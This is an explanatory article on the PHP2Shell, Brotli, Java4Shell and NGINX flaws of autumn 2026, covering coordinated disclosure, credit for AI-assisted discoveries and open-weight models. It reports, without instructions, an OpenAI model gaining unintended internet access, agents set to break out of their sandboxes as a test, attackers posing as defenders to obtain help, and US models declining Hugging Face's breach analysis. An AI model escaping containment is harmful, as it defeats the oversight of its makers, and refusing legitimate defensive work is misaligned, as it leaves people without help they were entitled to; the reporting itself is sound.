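# The web security flaw OpenAI reported in autumn 2026, and who will find the next one

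## The web's shared software and how its flaws are reported

Most websites depend on the same few pieces of software. On 21 October 2026 the developers of one of them, the programming language PHP, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reported the same day that the security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and that another firm, Wiz, had independently found both. OpenAI's models also helped find flaws in Brotli, Java and NGINX, which are also used on the web. The finders reported the flaws so that developers could fix them. The debate since then has been about who will find the next one, and whether it will be an attacker using a Chinese AI model that anyone can download.

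### From the browser to the server and back

When someone clicks a link, the browser looks up the site's name to find the right machine, connects to it and sends a request. This short message names the page and includes anything the visitor has typed into a form. A program on that machine, called a web server, receives the request. NGINX (pronounced "engine x") is one of the most common web servers. If the visitor wants an existing file, such as a photograph, NGINX can send it back. Large sites also place NGINX in front of many other machines to distribute incoming traffic among them.

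When someone requests a shopping basket or a page of search results, NGINX passes the request to another program, which assembles the page. On most sites this program runs on PHP. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) divides PHP into the scripts, which are the custom programs that make up a particular website, and the core, which is the engine and libraries that run them. Programmers call the engine an interpreter because it reads a script and executes it immediately. Many banks and other large companies use Java instead. Java developers translate their programs into an intermediate code in advance. A runtime, which is a program that stays loaded on the server, then executes that code and supplies it with memory, network connections and other basics. Node.js and Bun are runtimes for another language, JavaScript.

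Text shrinks well, so servers usually compress the finished page before sending it, and the browser expands it again. Brotli is a compression library, a package of ready-made code that developers include in their programs instead of writing their own. It runs on servers as well as in browsers, since Node.js and Bun both contain it.

A public website has to accept requests from anyone, so any of this software may have to handle data that a stranger has prepared. A mistake in the script behind a bookshop's basket lets an attacker target that bookshop, but a mistake in the PHP core exposes every newspaper, hospital and university that runs the same version, through no fault of their own. The October flaws were in the PHP core, and Jacobson points out that attackers can find PHP sites with automated tools. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, put PHP's share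 at nearly 70 per cent of all websites.

Shared code also spreads by copying. The makers of Linux operating systems package their own versions of PHP, hosting companies install it for thousands of customers at once, and a software firm may ship a product that contains Node.js, which in turn contains Brotli. A site's owner may never have heard of the library that puts the site at risk. Each of these suppliers also has to pass on any repair.

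PHP, like much of the code the web runs on, is open source, meaning anyone may read it, use it and propose changes. A maintainer looks after such a program and decides on its fixes. Many are volunteers, which Sabin counts among the reasons the modern internet is fragile.

### Flaws, exploits and scores

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. Many mistakes, such as a button in the wrong place, are bugs but not vulnerabilities. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a flaw to attack. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be hard, because the attacker may have to combine several mistakes, get past the operating system's protections and make the result work on machines they have never seen. Michael Leland of the software company Island told Sabin that defenders have always counted on that difficulty for time to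 make repairs, and that this time is shrinking fast.

Remote code execution means attackers can run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. It is about the worst thing a flaw in web software can allow, because the machine behind a website often holds the site's data, its users' details and the passwords to other systems. The October exploit's nickname, PHP2Shell, comes from the "shell", the command line an administrator uses to control a computer directly.

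A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known or that attackers exploit before a fix exists, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. Once a fix is released, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but any machine without the fix is as exposed as before, and attackers now know where to look for the flaw.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that maintainers and hosting companies can be sure they mean the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), also public, rates severity from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions, including whether an attack works over a network, whether it needs a password or a click from the victim, and how much damage it does. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical.

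Both PHP flaws scored 9.2 out of 10. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that early leaks had put the score at 10.0, but still considers 9.2 catastrophic. A score describes how bad an attack would be and what it would require, not how likely one is. Organisations can also label the same flaw differently. One of the Brotli flaws also scored 9.2, and GitHub, the main host of open-source code, labelled it Critical, while the Node.js project rated its own advisory High (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Review Finds Brotli Flaw With CVSS v4.0 Score of 9.2*, 2026). A library flaw may well matter more in some programs than in others, depending on what they pass to it.

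### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it, sell it, publish it at once or keep quiet. Most professional researchers instead follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately, then publish once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed.

Disclosure begins with a private report. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company first checks that a finding affects security. If an automated system found the flaw, a human security engineer must review the report before it goes out. A typical report names the consequence and the affected versions and, where possible, includes a demonstration the maintainer can use to reproduce the problem. OpenAI sends it to a security mailbox or through a private channel on GitHub. By default, its staff avoid public bug trackers, where an attacker could read the report as soon as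 the maintainer does.

The maintainers then have to confirm the flaw. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports about its own products within three business days, after which its security team investigates and asks the reporter to keep the details private. Volunteer projects often lack the staff for this, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports. Patch the Planet, the programme in which Calif made its find, began in June 2026 as a joint effort of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits. Its first week yielded hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). These figures come from one of the partners and don't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. The firm itself wrote that overstretched maintainers have to separate real flaws from "plausible-sounding false positives".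 Sabin likewise found security researchers sceptical of AI-written reports, since many had turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms. For this reason, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the June post that introduced the programme, promised that human experts would review the models' findings.

The maintainers then have to fix the flaw in each version they still support, without breaking sites that rely on the software's current behaviour. Other organisations may need to work alongside them. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) gives examples: a distributor adapts the fix to an older release, a hosting provider tests a temporary protection, and a security company writes filters that stop malicious traffic before it reaches the application. After the PHP episode, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for organising this kind of work.

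The maintainers then release a corrected version and publish an advisory listing the CVE number, the affected versions and the flaw's consequences. In open-source software, it is hard to release a fix without revealing the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed, even if there is no advisory.

Researchers have long disagreed about how long the finder of a flaw should wait before publishing it. Many set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a slow company cannot leave a report unaddressed indefinitely. OpenAI sets no deadline. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. Its policy still allows publication without the maintainer's consent in some cases, such as when there is credible evidence of attacks, or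 when the maintainer does not reply or does too little after being told. An open-ended timetable puts less pressure on volunteer maintainers than a deadline does, but it also lets dangerous flaws stay secret for longer, which is safe only as long as nobody else finds them.

A website stays unprotected until the person who runs it installs the new version. Visitors can do nothing, because PHP runs on the server, not on their computers. Jacobson advised owners, even those with a small blog, to check their administration panel or ask their hosting company. Access to the new version can also depend on one person. Before the October release, the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, warned users of a download site run by one volunteer that it would have no updates that day. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the volunteer managed it after all. Attackers work from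 the same announcement as owners. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream said his team had watched an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw (Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). This is only one case, but few organisations update all their servers in nine hours.

### Early warning against secrecy

Owners would install a fix faster if they knew it was coming, but warning them all would also alert attackers. As a compromise, the PHP Foundation published an advance notice that gave the day and hour of the release, the number of flaws and their scores, but not where in PHP the flaws were. The foundation also promised an earlier release if details leaked or attacks began. Some owners acted on the notice alone. Mowshowitz records that the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts until the fix arrived, and that the site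 Something Awful shut its forums.

But an attacker who sees a notice of this kind learns which program to search and that it contains something worth finding. "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability," OpenAI wrote in the proposal that Zorz describes. The company would judge which organisations should hear early by how many others each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can be trusted with the information, but the maintainers would make the final choice.

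The list has to be short because each person added to it makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting it slip. The chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, with 20 people, and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, with 200. The 1 per cent is invented, and real leaks are hardly independent, but any fixed risk per person accumulates in this way. In the PHP case, the secret came out more than six hours before the planned release. But each hosting company left off the list may have thousands of customers with no protection on the day of release. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance these risks, so it evidently does not consider the matter settled.

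### Frontier and open-weight models

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program that runs them. Training sets the numbers. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model, which commentators often call an "open model", is one whose file anyone can download, run and alter. A model could in principle be both. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a frontier model that rivals its American competitors. The makers of the strongest models usually keep the weights to themselves, though, and sell access over the internet.

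That arrangement lets the maker act against misuse in several ways. Every request passes through its machines, so it can monitor what people ask for. It can train the model to refuse certain work, or hand the request to a weaker model. In July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had protections meant to block such work. The maker can also withdraw access. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the company's ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind a covert propaganda campaign of Chinese origin, and a maker can close a hacker's account in the same way. It can also give trusted defenders access that the public doesn't have, as OpenAI did when it let Trail of Bits use a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

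These controls let some attackers through and block some defenders, because a request to examine code for flaws looks much the same whoever sends it. ChinaTechNews reports that attackers have got models to help them by posing as defenders. But when Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, asked leading American models to analyse data from a break-in on its own systems, they declined. It turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai.

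The maker of an open-weight model can train it to refuse some requests before release and can restrict the version it hosts itself. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) tested a later model, GLM-5.3-flash, and found that Z.ai does both. But once the maker publishes the weights, it can't see requests to downloaded copies, cut off their users, or stop other people from altering the model so that it no longer refuses. jyn reports that an outside group had done so within about a week of the release. jyn also estimates that the hardware to run the model costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, which a small criminal group or a small hospital's IT department could afford.

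## The PHP flaws announced in October 2026

The two flaws that PHP's developers fixed on 21 October are known as PHP2Shell. CVE-2026-109618, the out-of-memory flaw, and CVE-2026-109619, the stale-state flaw, are both in the PHP core code that manages memory and handles errors. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nearly every request to a PHP site touches that code. This made the flaws serious and hard to fix without breaking something else.

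### What an attacker could do

Either flaw could let an attacker run code remotely without a username or password. When a request fails badly, for instance by running out of memory, PHP has to abandon it and clean up before handling the next one. The faulty code could leave behind damaged or outdated data, which PHP might later use as if it were valid.

An attacker could also read parts of the server's memory. In Wiz's own account of the flaws, also titled *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari, Ohfeld and colleagues (2026) warn that this memory may contain passwords, login tokens and certificates, some from other visitors' requests. A stolen password still works after the fix is installed, so its owner has to change it as well.

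The Wiz researchers took over test copies of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three programs for building websites, without logging in. They chose these only as examples, since the mistakes were in PHP itself.

A site's exposure depended partly on how its server ran PHP. The Apache web server can run PHP inside itself, an arrangement called mod_php. In that setup, the out-of-memory flaw was exploitable with default settings, before any of the site's own code ran. Many other sites run PHP as a separate service called PHP-FPM, where the evidence is less clear. The PHP Foundation wrote that its developers had confirmed remote code execution there too, but only through an application's own code. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, wrote that the finders' analysis covered PHP-FPM but that they had no complete exploit for it. The two statements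 are compatible if Daubois meant an exploit that works whatever application the site uses.

The foundation was also more cautious than Wiz about the stale-state flaw. It had confirmed a crash itself. It mentioned one takeover, of a real application under mod_php, and attributed it to the person who reported the flaw. Wiz listed takeovers of both Drupal and WordPress.

According to Tzadik and colleagues, at least one of the flaws affects every PHP version released in the past decade and goes back to version 5.4 (2012). The fixed releases are 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12. The PHP project no longer updates anything older than the 8.2 series, so sites running older versions had to upgrade or find a patch elsewhere. OffSeq, a site that tracks threats, also lists patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but these are not among the releases the foundation announced that day.

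*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 per cent, disclosed a version that the PHP project had stopped supporting. The true share running unsupported versions may be higher, because a server need not disclose its version.

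The October patch did not fully fix PHP2Shell, although Tzadik and colleagues wrote that it fixed the problem "at its core" and eliminated all its variants. In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws that allowed remote code execution, and one of those patches addressed the incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Where the 70 per cent comes from

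Journalists repeated that PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites, often without saying who had counted. Greig linked the figure to Wiz, which had stated it as a fact about all websites. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, linked it to W3Techs, which surveys the technology websites use. W3Techs bases its percentage only on sites whose server-side programming language it can identify, so the figure is an estimate for the rest.

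The 70 per cent figure is also a count of sites, not of computers or visitors. A hosting company may keep thousands of small sites on one machine, and an abandoned blog counts as much as Wikipedia, which also runs on PHP. The figure is a reasonable measure of PHP's reach, but it is at best an upper limit on how much of the web an attacker could have seized, since that depended on the version of PHP and how the server ran it.

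### What people knew before 2026

People had come close to finding the out-of-memory flaw for years. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* starts in 2004, when Stefan Esser, a PHP security specialist who now works with the firm, found the first remotely exploitable flaw connected with PHP's memory limit. In 2020 someone reported a seemingly harmless bug to the PHP project. Calif now regards it as an early sign of the 2026 problem, though the link is much easier to see in hindsight.

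The problem was noticed again in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in years, and this sighting caused most of the later criticism. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for the audit, and the security firm Quarkslab carried it out. Calif credits the auditors with the rediscovery. The PHP Foundation says that one of PHP's core developers, working under contract to the foundation, noticed the first signs while fixing something else Quarkslab had reported. The foundation was closer to these events, so its account is probably the better one.

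The developers suspected that attackers might be able to exploit the problem, but nobody found a way to do it, and other bugs with obvious consequences took priority. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback. One kind would have broken existing sites, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to many add-ons written by outside programmers, whom the team saw no way to coordinate.

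The team made decisions by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix. The few people who understood the engine well enough had many other duties, and work stopped and restarted over months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and has since let the security team decide by majority. Constantin (2026) adds in *A structural failure* that the foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to help pay for its security.

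Maintainers had known of one of the two bugs for about two years. The foundation admitted this on the day of the release, and *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) brought it back into the news on 4 November. The maintainers knew of the fault and had a theory about how it might be dangerous, but they didn't know that a stranger could use it to take over a server.

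In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) is too generous to the maintainers in writing that the bugs found in 2024 "couldn't be exploited, so they weren't fixed". The out-of-memory bug could be exploited, though nobody had shown how, and disagreement over the fix also delayed the repair.

### The audit and the August reports

Earlier in 2026, before Calif was involved, the foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP's code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI then invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, and Calif picked PHP as a target. Esser put the firm in touch with Volker Dusch, who works on AI and security at the foundation. The audit began on 30 July.

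The main dates come from several places:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts its audit | Calif, PHP Foundation |
| 1 August | Calif makes its first find | Calif |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI each report the out-of-memory problem | PHP Foundation |
| 19 August | Wiz makes its own find | Press reports |
| 21 August | Calif finds the stale-state flaw | Press reports |
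| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack | PHP Foundation |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack | PHP Foundation |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes | PHP Foundation |

Calif's own page therefore supports the press account of the first find, and PHP's records support the dates on which Calif and Wiz sent their reports. The foundation's chronology only covers when flaws were reported, so it neither confirms nor contradicts 19 August as the date of Wiz's find. The date is consistent with the chronology, since it leaves Wiz five days to prepare a report.

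The 21 August date is harder to interpret because the accounts disagree about who found the second flaw. OpenAI credited Calif with "a critical flaw" and Wiz with discovering and reporting both flaws. Calif wrote that it, OpenAI and Wiz had discovered them.

Part of the difficulty is that the count of two is somewhat arbitrary, since researchers can agree on all the technical facts and still count the finds differently. Tzadik and colleagues describe four exploitable bugs, which the catalogue groups under two CVE numbers. The foundation treats the August and September reports as different ways of reaching one underlying mistake.

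The foundation identifies the researcher who sent Calif's report on 11 August as Ryan A. His report described remote code execution that needed no special conditions and had the same root cause as the problem from 2024. It arrived during a busy period for the security team, which published 15 CVEs from 1 July to mid-October and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check reports and group those with a common cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

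From 11 August the out-of-memory problem was the top priority for everyone who worked on security at the foundation, and they eventually worked on it around the clock, including weekends. They released the fixes 71 days after the first report.

### The announcement of 21 October

The partners had planned to publish on Thursday 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th. PHP's security team then announced that it would release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, as Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. They came out 20 minutes early, at 13:40 UTC, according to a joint statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The US National Security Agency was among the bodies that urged organisations to install the fixes.

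In its announcement the same day, OpenAI wrote that it had "led a coalition of maintainers, researchers, and security providers" over the previous two months to deal with the flaws. It said PHP's maintainers had led the fixes and the release, while OpenAI's staff and firms such as Wiz and Cloudflare contributed research, technical support and coordination.

*PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence of what it calls a "Defender's Window", a period in which defenders have strong AI for finding flaws and most attackers do not. OpenAI called the flaws one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme for defenders with few resources.

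The defenders seem to have found the flaws first. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest known attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the fixes. The defenders had therefore lost at least part of any lead they had in August before site owners could install the fixes.

### How far "OpenAI found it" is accurate

Much of the coverage gave the credit to OpenAI or its model. Fortune, for example, ran Jacobson's article under a title that credited only an OpenAI model. But on the day of the release, OpenAI itself posted that its models "helped researchers discover" the flaws, and in its announcement it said that Calif had found them using GPT-5.6 Sol.

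Calif's researchers chose PHP, decided what to look for and wrote the report. They based their questions on Esser's earlier work. Greig adds that Calif used social media to credit another researcher with the initial discovery and an exploit, so even "Calif found it" may leave out one person's work. OpenAI paid for the audit through Patch the Planet and made the model. If OpenAI had done nothing else, "OpenAI found it" would be wrong, because funding a search and supplying the tool for it don't amount to making the discovery.

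But the foundation says OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on 11 August, the same day as Calif, and sent in further ways to attack it in September. PHP's advisory credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI. It is odd that two reports of such an old problem arrived on the same day, one of them from the company that was funding the other finder's audit, and the foundation doesn't explain the timing. Its record gives the date OpenAI reported the problem but not the date OpenAI found it, so it's unclear from the record whether OpenAI or Calif found it first.

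Krazit wrote that OpenAI and Wiz "later verified" Calif's discovery, which understates what they did. OpenAI wrote that Wiz had discovered both flaws independently, and it had little reason to exaggerate the work of a firm owned by Google. Greig went beyond the evidence by including Trail of Bits among the finders, since the foundation says only that Trail of Bits has more recently been auditing PHP.

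According to Constantin, Wiz used three tools: its own Wiz Atlas, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz's use of Gemini is the only visible connection with Google's Gemini team, which PHP's credits don't name as a finder. Google was also one of many companies that prepared temporary protections for customers who couldn't install the fix at once.

Wiz and Calif found the flaw independently in the sense that matters for disclosure, because neither had to hear of it from the other. But both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their finds were not independent tests of what different AI models can do. OpenAI's technology probably played a wider part in the discovery than its staff did.

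OpenAI was one of three organisations that found the out-of-memory problem in August 2026. Crediting OpenAI alone leaves out Calif, Wiz and the PHP developer who noticed the problem two years earlier.

### What AI added to the earlier knowledge

PHP's developers already knew about the fault and suspected it was dangerous. For two years, however, that danger had been only theoretical, while the drawbacks of each possible fix were clear. The August reports confirmed their suspicion and changed their priorities. Once Calif had shown that a stranger could take over a server, delaying was more dangerous than any of the fixes.

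How much of that proof came from the models is disputed. Tzadik and colleagues wrote that the exploit required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". With frontier models, they could develop working exploits and adapt them to several applications in hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that AI-assisted researchers had needed two weeks to exploit a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. Two weeks is about right, since Calif reported 12 days after starting its audit. But the bug was much older than two years, and the developers had also been stumped over which fix to choose. A working exploit made that choice urgent but didn't make it easier.

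Calif gave the model less credit. According to Constantin, the firm said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more, and that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts. There is some support for this. Claude Mythos, an advanced model, had scanned the same code earlier in the year, yet the foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear.

Three organisations reported the problem within two weeks of each other, after it had been in the code for more than a decade. This timing suggests that Esser's knowledge was not decisive, because otherwise Calif would probably have been alone, or at least well ahead. Something must have made the flaw easier to find or exploit in the summer of 2026, and better models are the obvious candidate. Nobody has published a test in which equally skilled people attempt the same audit with and without the model,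 which would settle the matter. All of the firms also have something to sell, whether it is AI or the expertise of the people who use it.

Krazit describes Patch the Planet as a way for open-source projects to use OpenAI's restricted security models, but Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools. If so, the AI that helped expose PHP2Shell was not reserved for defenders. OpenAI's protections on GPT-5.6 Sol might still have made it hard for an ordinary customer to repeat the work, but they would not stop someone running an equally capable open-weight model.

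## The Brotli, Java and NGINX flaws

OpenAI shares the credit for the PHP flaws with Calif and Wiz, but it found and reported the flaw in Brotli, the compression library, on its own. Calif found the Java flaw that became public in November. The Brotli and Java flaws both scored 9.2, the same as the PHP flaws, but they differ considerably in whom they endanger and how much work an attack takes.

### OpenAI's find in Brotli

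OpenAI came across the Brotli flaw while testing its own security. After one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September 2026, the company paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the defences, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

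The Brotli flaw was found during the same exercise. Reuters credits OpenAI with the discovery but doesn't say which parts of the work were done by the agents and which by the people who ran them. Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of OpenAI Codex Security reported the flaw to Node.js, according to VPNLab.io's *Brotli flaw CVE-2026-111497 hits Node.js, Python and Bun* (2026).

The mistake was in Brotli's decoder, the part that expands compressed data. Malformed data could make it write outside the memory it was supposed to use. This could crash the program, leak other data in its memory, or let an attacker run code remotely. Google, which makes Brotli, released three corrected versions (1.0.10, 1.1.1 and 1.2.1), in which the decoder detects the malformed data and stops.

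Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, but they didn't know then that it was a security flaw, and they released no new version. OpenNET's *Критическая уязвимость в декодировщике Brotli* (2026), a Russian news report, also dates OpenAI's discovery to February. But Reuters, reporting OpenAI's own statement, places the discovery in an exercise that followed the September incident. OpenNET probably confused the date of the correction with that of the discovery.

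For about eight months, anyone could read the corrected code, but everyone who relied on Brotli's numbered releases still had the faulty version. OpenAI's contribution was to recognise that the mistake was dangerous. The August reports had done much the same for PHP, but Brotli's developers already had a fix and needed only a reason to release it sooner.

Node.js, which contains its own copy of Brotli, gave its users a week's warning. Its notice of 14 October, *Wednesday, October 21, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), gave the release date and the highest severity rating, High. Unlike the PHP Foundation's notice, it didn't give the number of flaws, and it named no component. The release came out on the same day as the PHP fixes and repaired ten flaws in the three supported versions, according to The Hacker News' *Node.js Brotli Decoder Bug Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (2026). The project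 no longer repairs Node.js 20 or older, so anyone using those versions has to upgrade to get fixes.

### Who was exposed

A program is at risk from the Brotli flaw only if it decompresses data that someone else controls. A Node.js program does this automatically when it fetches a Brotli-compressed page from another site. The website's own software may therefore fetch the harmful data, whereas with the PHP flaws the attacker sends a request to the website. *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), an anonymous site about the flaw, gives link previews, web crawlers and features that import a file from a web address as examples.

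Some programs also decompress data that visitors send them. Node.js's built-in web server doesn't do this by itself, but some popular add-ons do. So a site that runs on Node.js isn't necessarily open to attack, and its owner may have to check its add-ons to find out.

Node.js was one of many programs that included the faulty decoder. Reuters also names Bun and Envoy, a program that directs traffic between servers. OpenNET's list includes browsers, image viewers and firmware, the software that starts a computer. Several Python packages for fetching web pages use Brotli whenever a copy is installed, even if the programmer didn't ask for it.

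Each project that keeps a private copy has to replace it separately, and an operating system update doesn't help. *Broccoli2Shell* reports a 24 October search of GitHub for such copies. The search found the faulty code still in the .NET runtime, which runs programs written for Microsoft's platform, and in a PHP add-on whose developers were working on a fix.

Many developers use tools that check a project's packages against public lists of flaws. Three of these tools didn't reliably warn Python users at first, because the CVE record named Google's original code and not the Python packages that contain copies of it. GitHub has since added the packages to its advisory. Developers also need to restart running programs after installing the new version, because those programs keep the old decoder in memory until then.

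Brotli's rewrites in several other languages were largely safe. An attacker could have crashed the Go version, but only Google's decoder, written in C, allowed remote code execution.

### From demonstration to attack

It was unclear at first how easily an attacker could use the Brotli flaw to achieve remote code execution. On 22 October someone published a demonstration that ran code only on a copy of Node.js that the demonstration's author had deliberately weakened. Against a standard copy, it caused a crash and a limited leak of memory. The Hacker News reported no attacks as of that day.

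But by 24 October, according to OpenNET, the security company Imperva had recorded an attack on standard copies of Node.js 24.22.0 running under Linux on ARM64 processors. Previdian's *CVE-2026-111497 Exploitation Attempts Observed* dates the first attempts seen by its own sensors to 27 October. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now lists the flaw in its catalogue of exploited flaws.

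None of this establishes how many attackers succeeded. Sensors record attempted attacks, and Previdian sells early warnings, so it has a commercial interest in finding threats. CISA's listing is better evidence, since the agency wants reliable signs of real attacks before it adds a flaw, but it counts failed attempts too. Still, the demonstration of 22 October was a poor guide to the danger, because it showed what one person had managed within a day of the release, and many others could keep trying.

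### Java4Shell

The next of these flaws to get a nickname was in OpenJDK, the most widely used Java runtime. Calif's *Java4Shell*, published on 17 November, describes it. After PHP2Shell, the firm's researchers realised that many people didn't know what PHP was, so they chose a more familiar target.

The flaw, CVE-2026-114938, is in the decoder for Base64, a common way of writing binary data, such as a photograph, as text. Programs use Base64 for logins, file uploads and network messages. Malformed text could make the decoder overwrite neighbouring memory. An attacker without a password could use this to run code on the server or read secrets from it. Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in encryption software that became public in 2014, also let attackers read secrets from servers.

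Java is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake by managing memory and checking each access at runtime. But parts of the Java runtime are written in lower-level languages that have no such checks. The mistake was in hand-written instructions that OpenJDK's developers had used to decode Base64 faster by processing many bytes at once.

Quang Luong, a researcher at Calif, found the Java flaw in one hour and built a first working exploit in two more. The AI use cost less than $200 in total. Calif reportedly used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI's role was to provide one of the tools. The firm calls its method the "centaur hacker", in which the AI supplies the power and the researchers supply the context.

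The $200 covers only what Calif paid for the models, not Luong's pay. Luong's experience also mattered. Some months earlier he had almost given up on a phone flaw as unexploitable, and his write-up of Java4Shell starts with what he learned from working on it. We also can't tell from the $200 how much unsuccessful searches cost, and an attacker has to pay for those too. Even if the full cost were a hundred times higher, $20,000 would be within reach of many criminal groups. In a case like this, attackers are more likely to lack people like Luong than money.

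Two limits make Java4Shell harder to use. The faulty code runs only on x86-64 processors (the kind made by Intel and AMD) that support the special instructions, so a server with an ARM processor is safe from it. An attacker also has to adapt the attack to each program, because programs use Base64 in different ways.

The processor limit is firm, because a machine that never runs the faulty code can't be attacked through it. The need for a separate exploit protects less than it used to. Calif first developed general strategies and tools, then had AI agents apply them. By its account, the agents built most of the later exploits almost by themselves. The firm took over eleven widely used products in their default settings. It needed no login for six of them, including the project-tracking program Jira and the software-building tool Jenkins, but did need one for the other five, including the search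 engine Elasticsearch.

Another researcher, known as samczsun, sent Calif an exploit that works against Java programs that connect to a hostile server. So, as with Brotli, a program could be at risk even if it offers no service to the outside world.

Calif argues that the fast decoder helps programs that handle enormous amounts of Base64, but that everyone else received the same code and the same risk. The firm suggests using AI to find and remove code that a system doesn't need, which it calls "vibe-uncoding". Its other example is Squidbleed, a flaw that had been in the Squid web proxy since 1997, in the code that handles FTP, an old method of transferring files. Calif admits that removing code is harder than it sounds, because other programs may depend on it in ways nobody remembers. The idea suits Java4Shell well, because a slower decoder would be enough for most programs. It would have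 helped less with Brotli, because the faulty code was part of the decoder's ordinary work.

Five flaws in NGINX also became public between 17 and 19 November. A flaw in NGINX can expose a site whatever language its pages are written in. But some NGINX modules do nothing until the site's owner turns them on, and a flaw in a module that is off doesn't endanger the site. Counting the flaws therefore doesn't reveal how many sites are at risk.

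### Three flaws with the same score

The PHP, Brotli and Java flaws all scored 9.2, but the finds and the practical limits were quite different:

| | PHP (out-of-memory flaw) | Brotli | Java4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finder** | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, after a PHP developer had noticed the fault | OpenAI | Calif |
| **AI used** | GPT-5.6 Sol; Wiz also used Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's agents took part in the exercise | Reportedly OpenAI and Anthropic models |
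| **Reporter** | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | Two OpenAI staff | Calif |
| **Score** | 9.2 | 9.2 from GitHub; High from Node.js | 9.2 |
| **Main limits** | Open to attack in default settings only under mod_php | The program must expand Brotli data from someone else | Certain x86-64 processors; a separate exploit for each application |

The identical scores are less of a coincidence than they look. Under version 4.0 of CVSS, a flaw that lets a stranger take full control of a machine over a network, without a password or a click from the victim, scores 9.3 if the attack works in all circumstances. If it works only under certain conditions, such as particular settings, the score falls to 9.2. A flaw that exposes every server can therefore score only a tenth of a point higher than one that exposes a small fraction of them.

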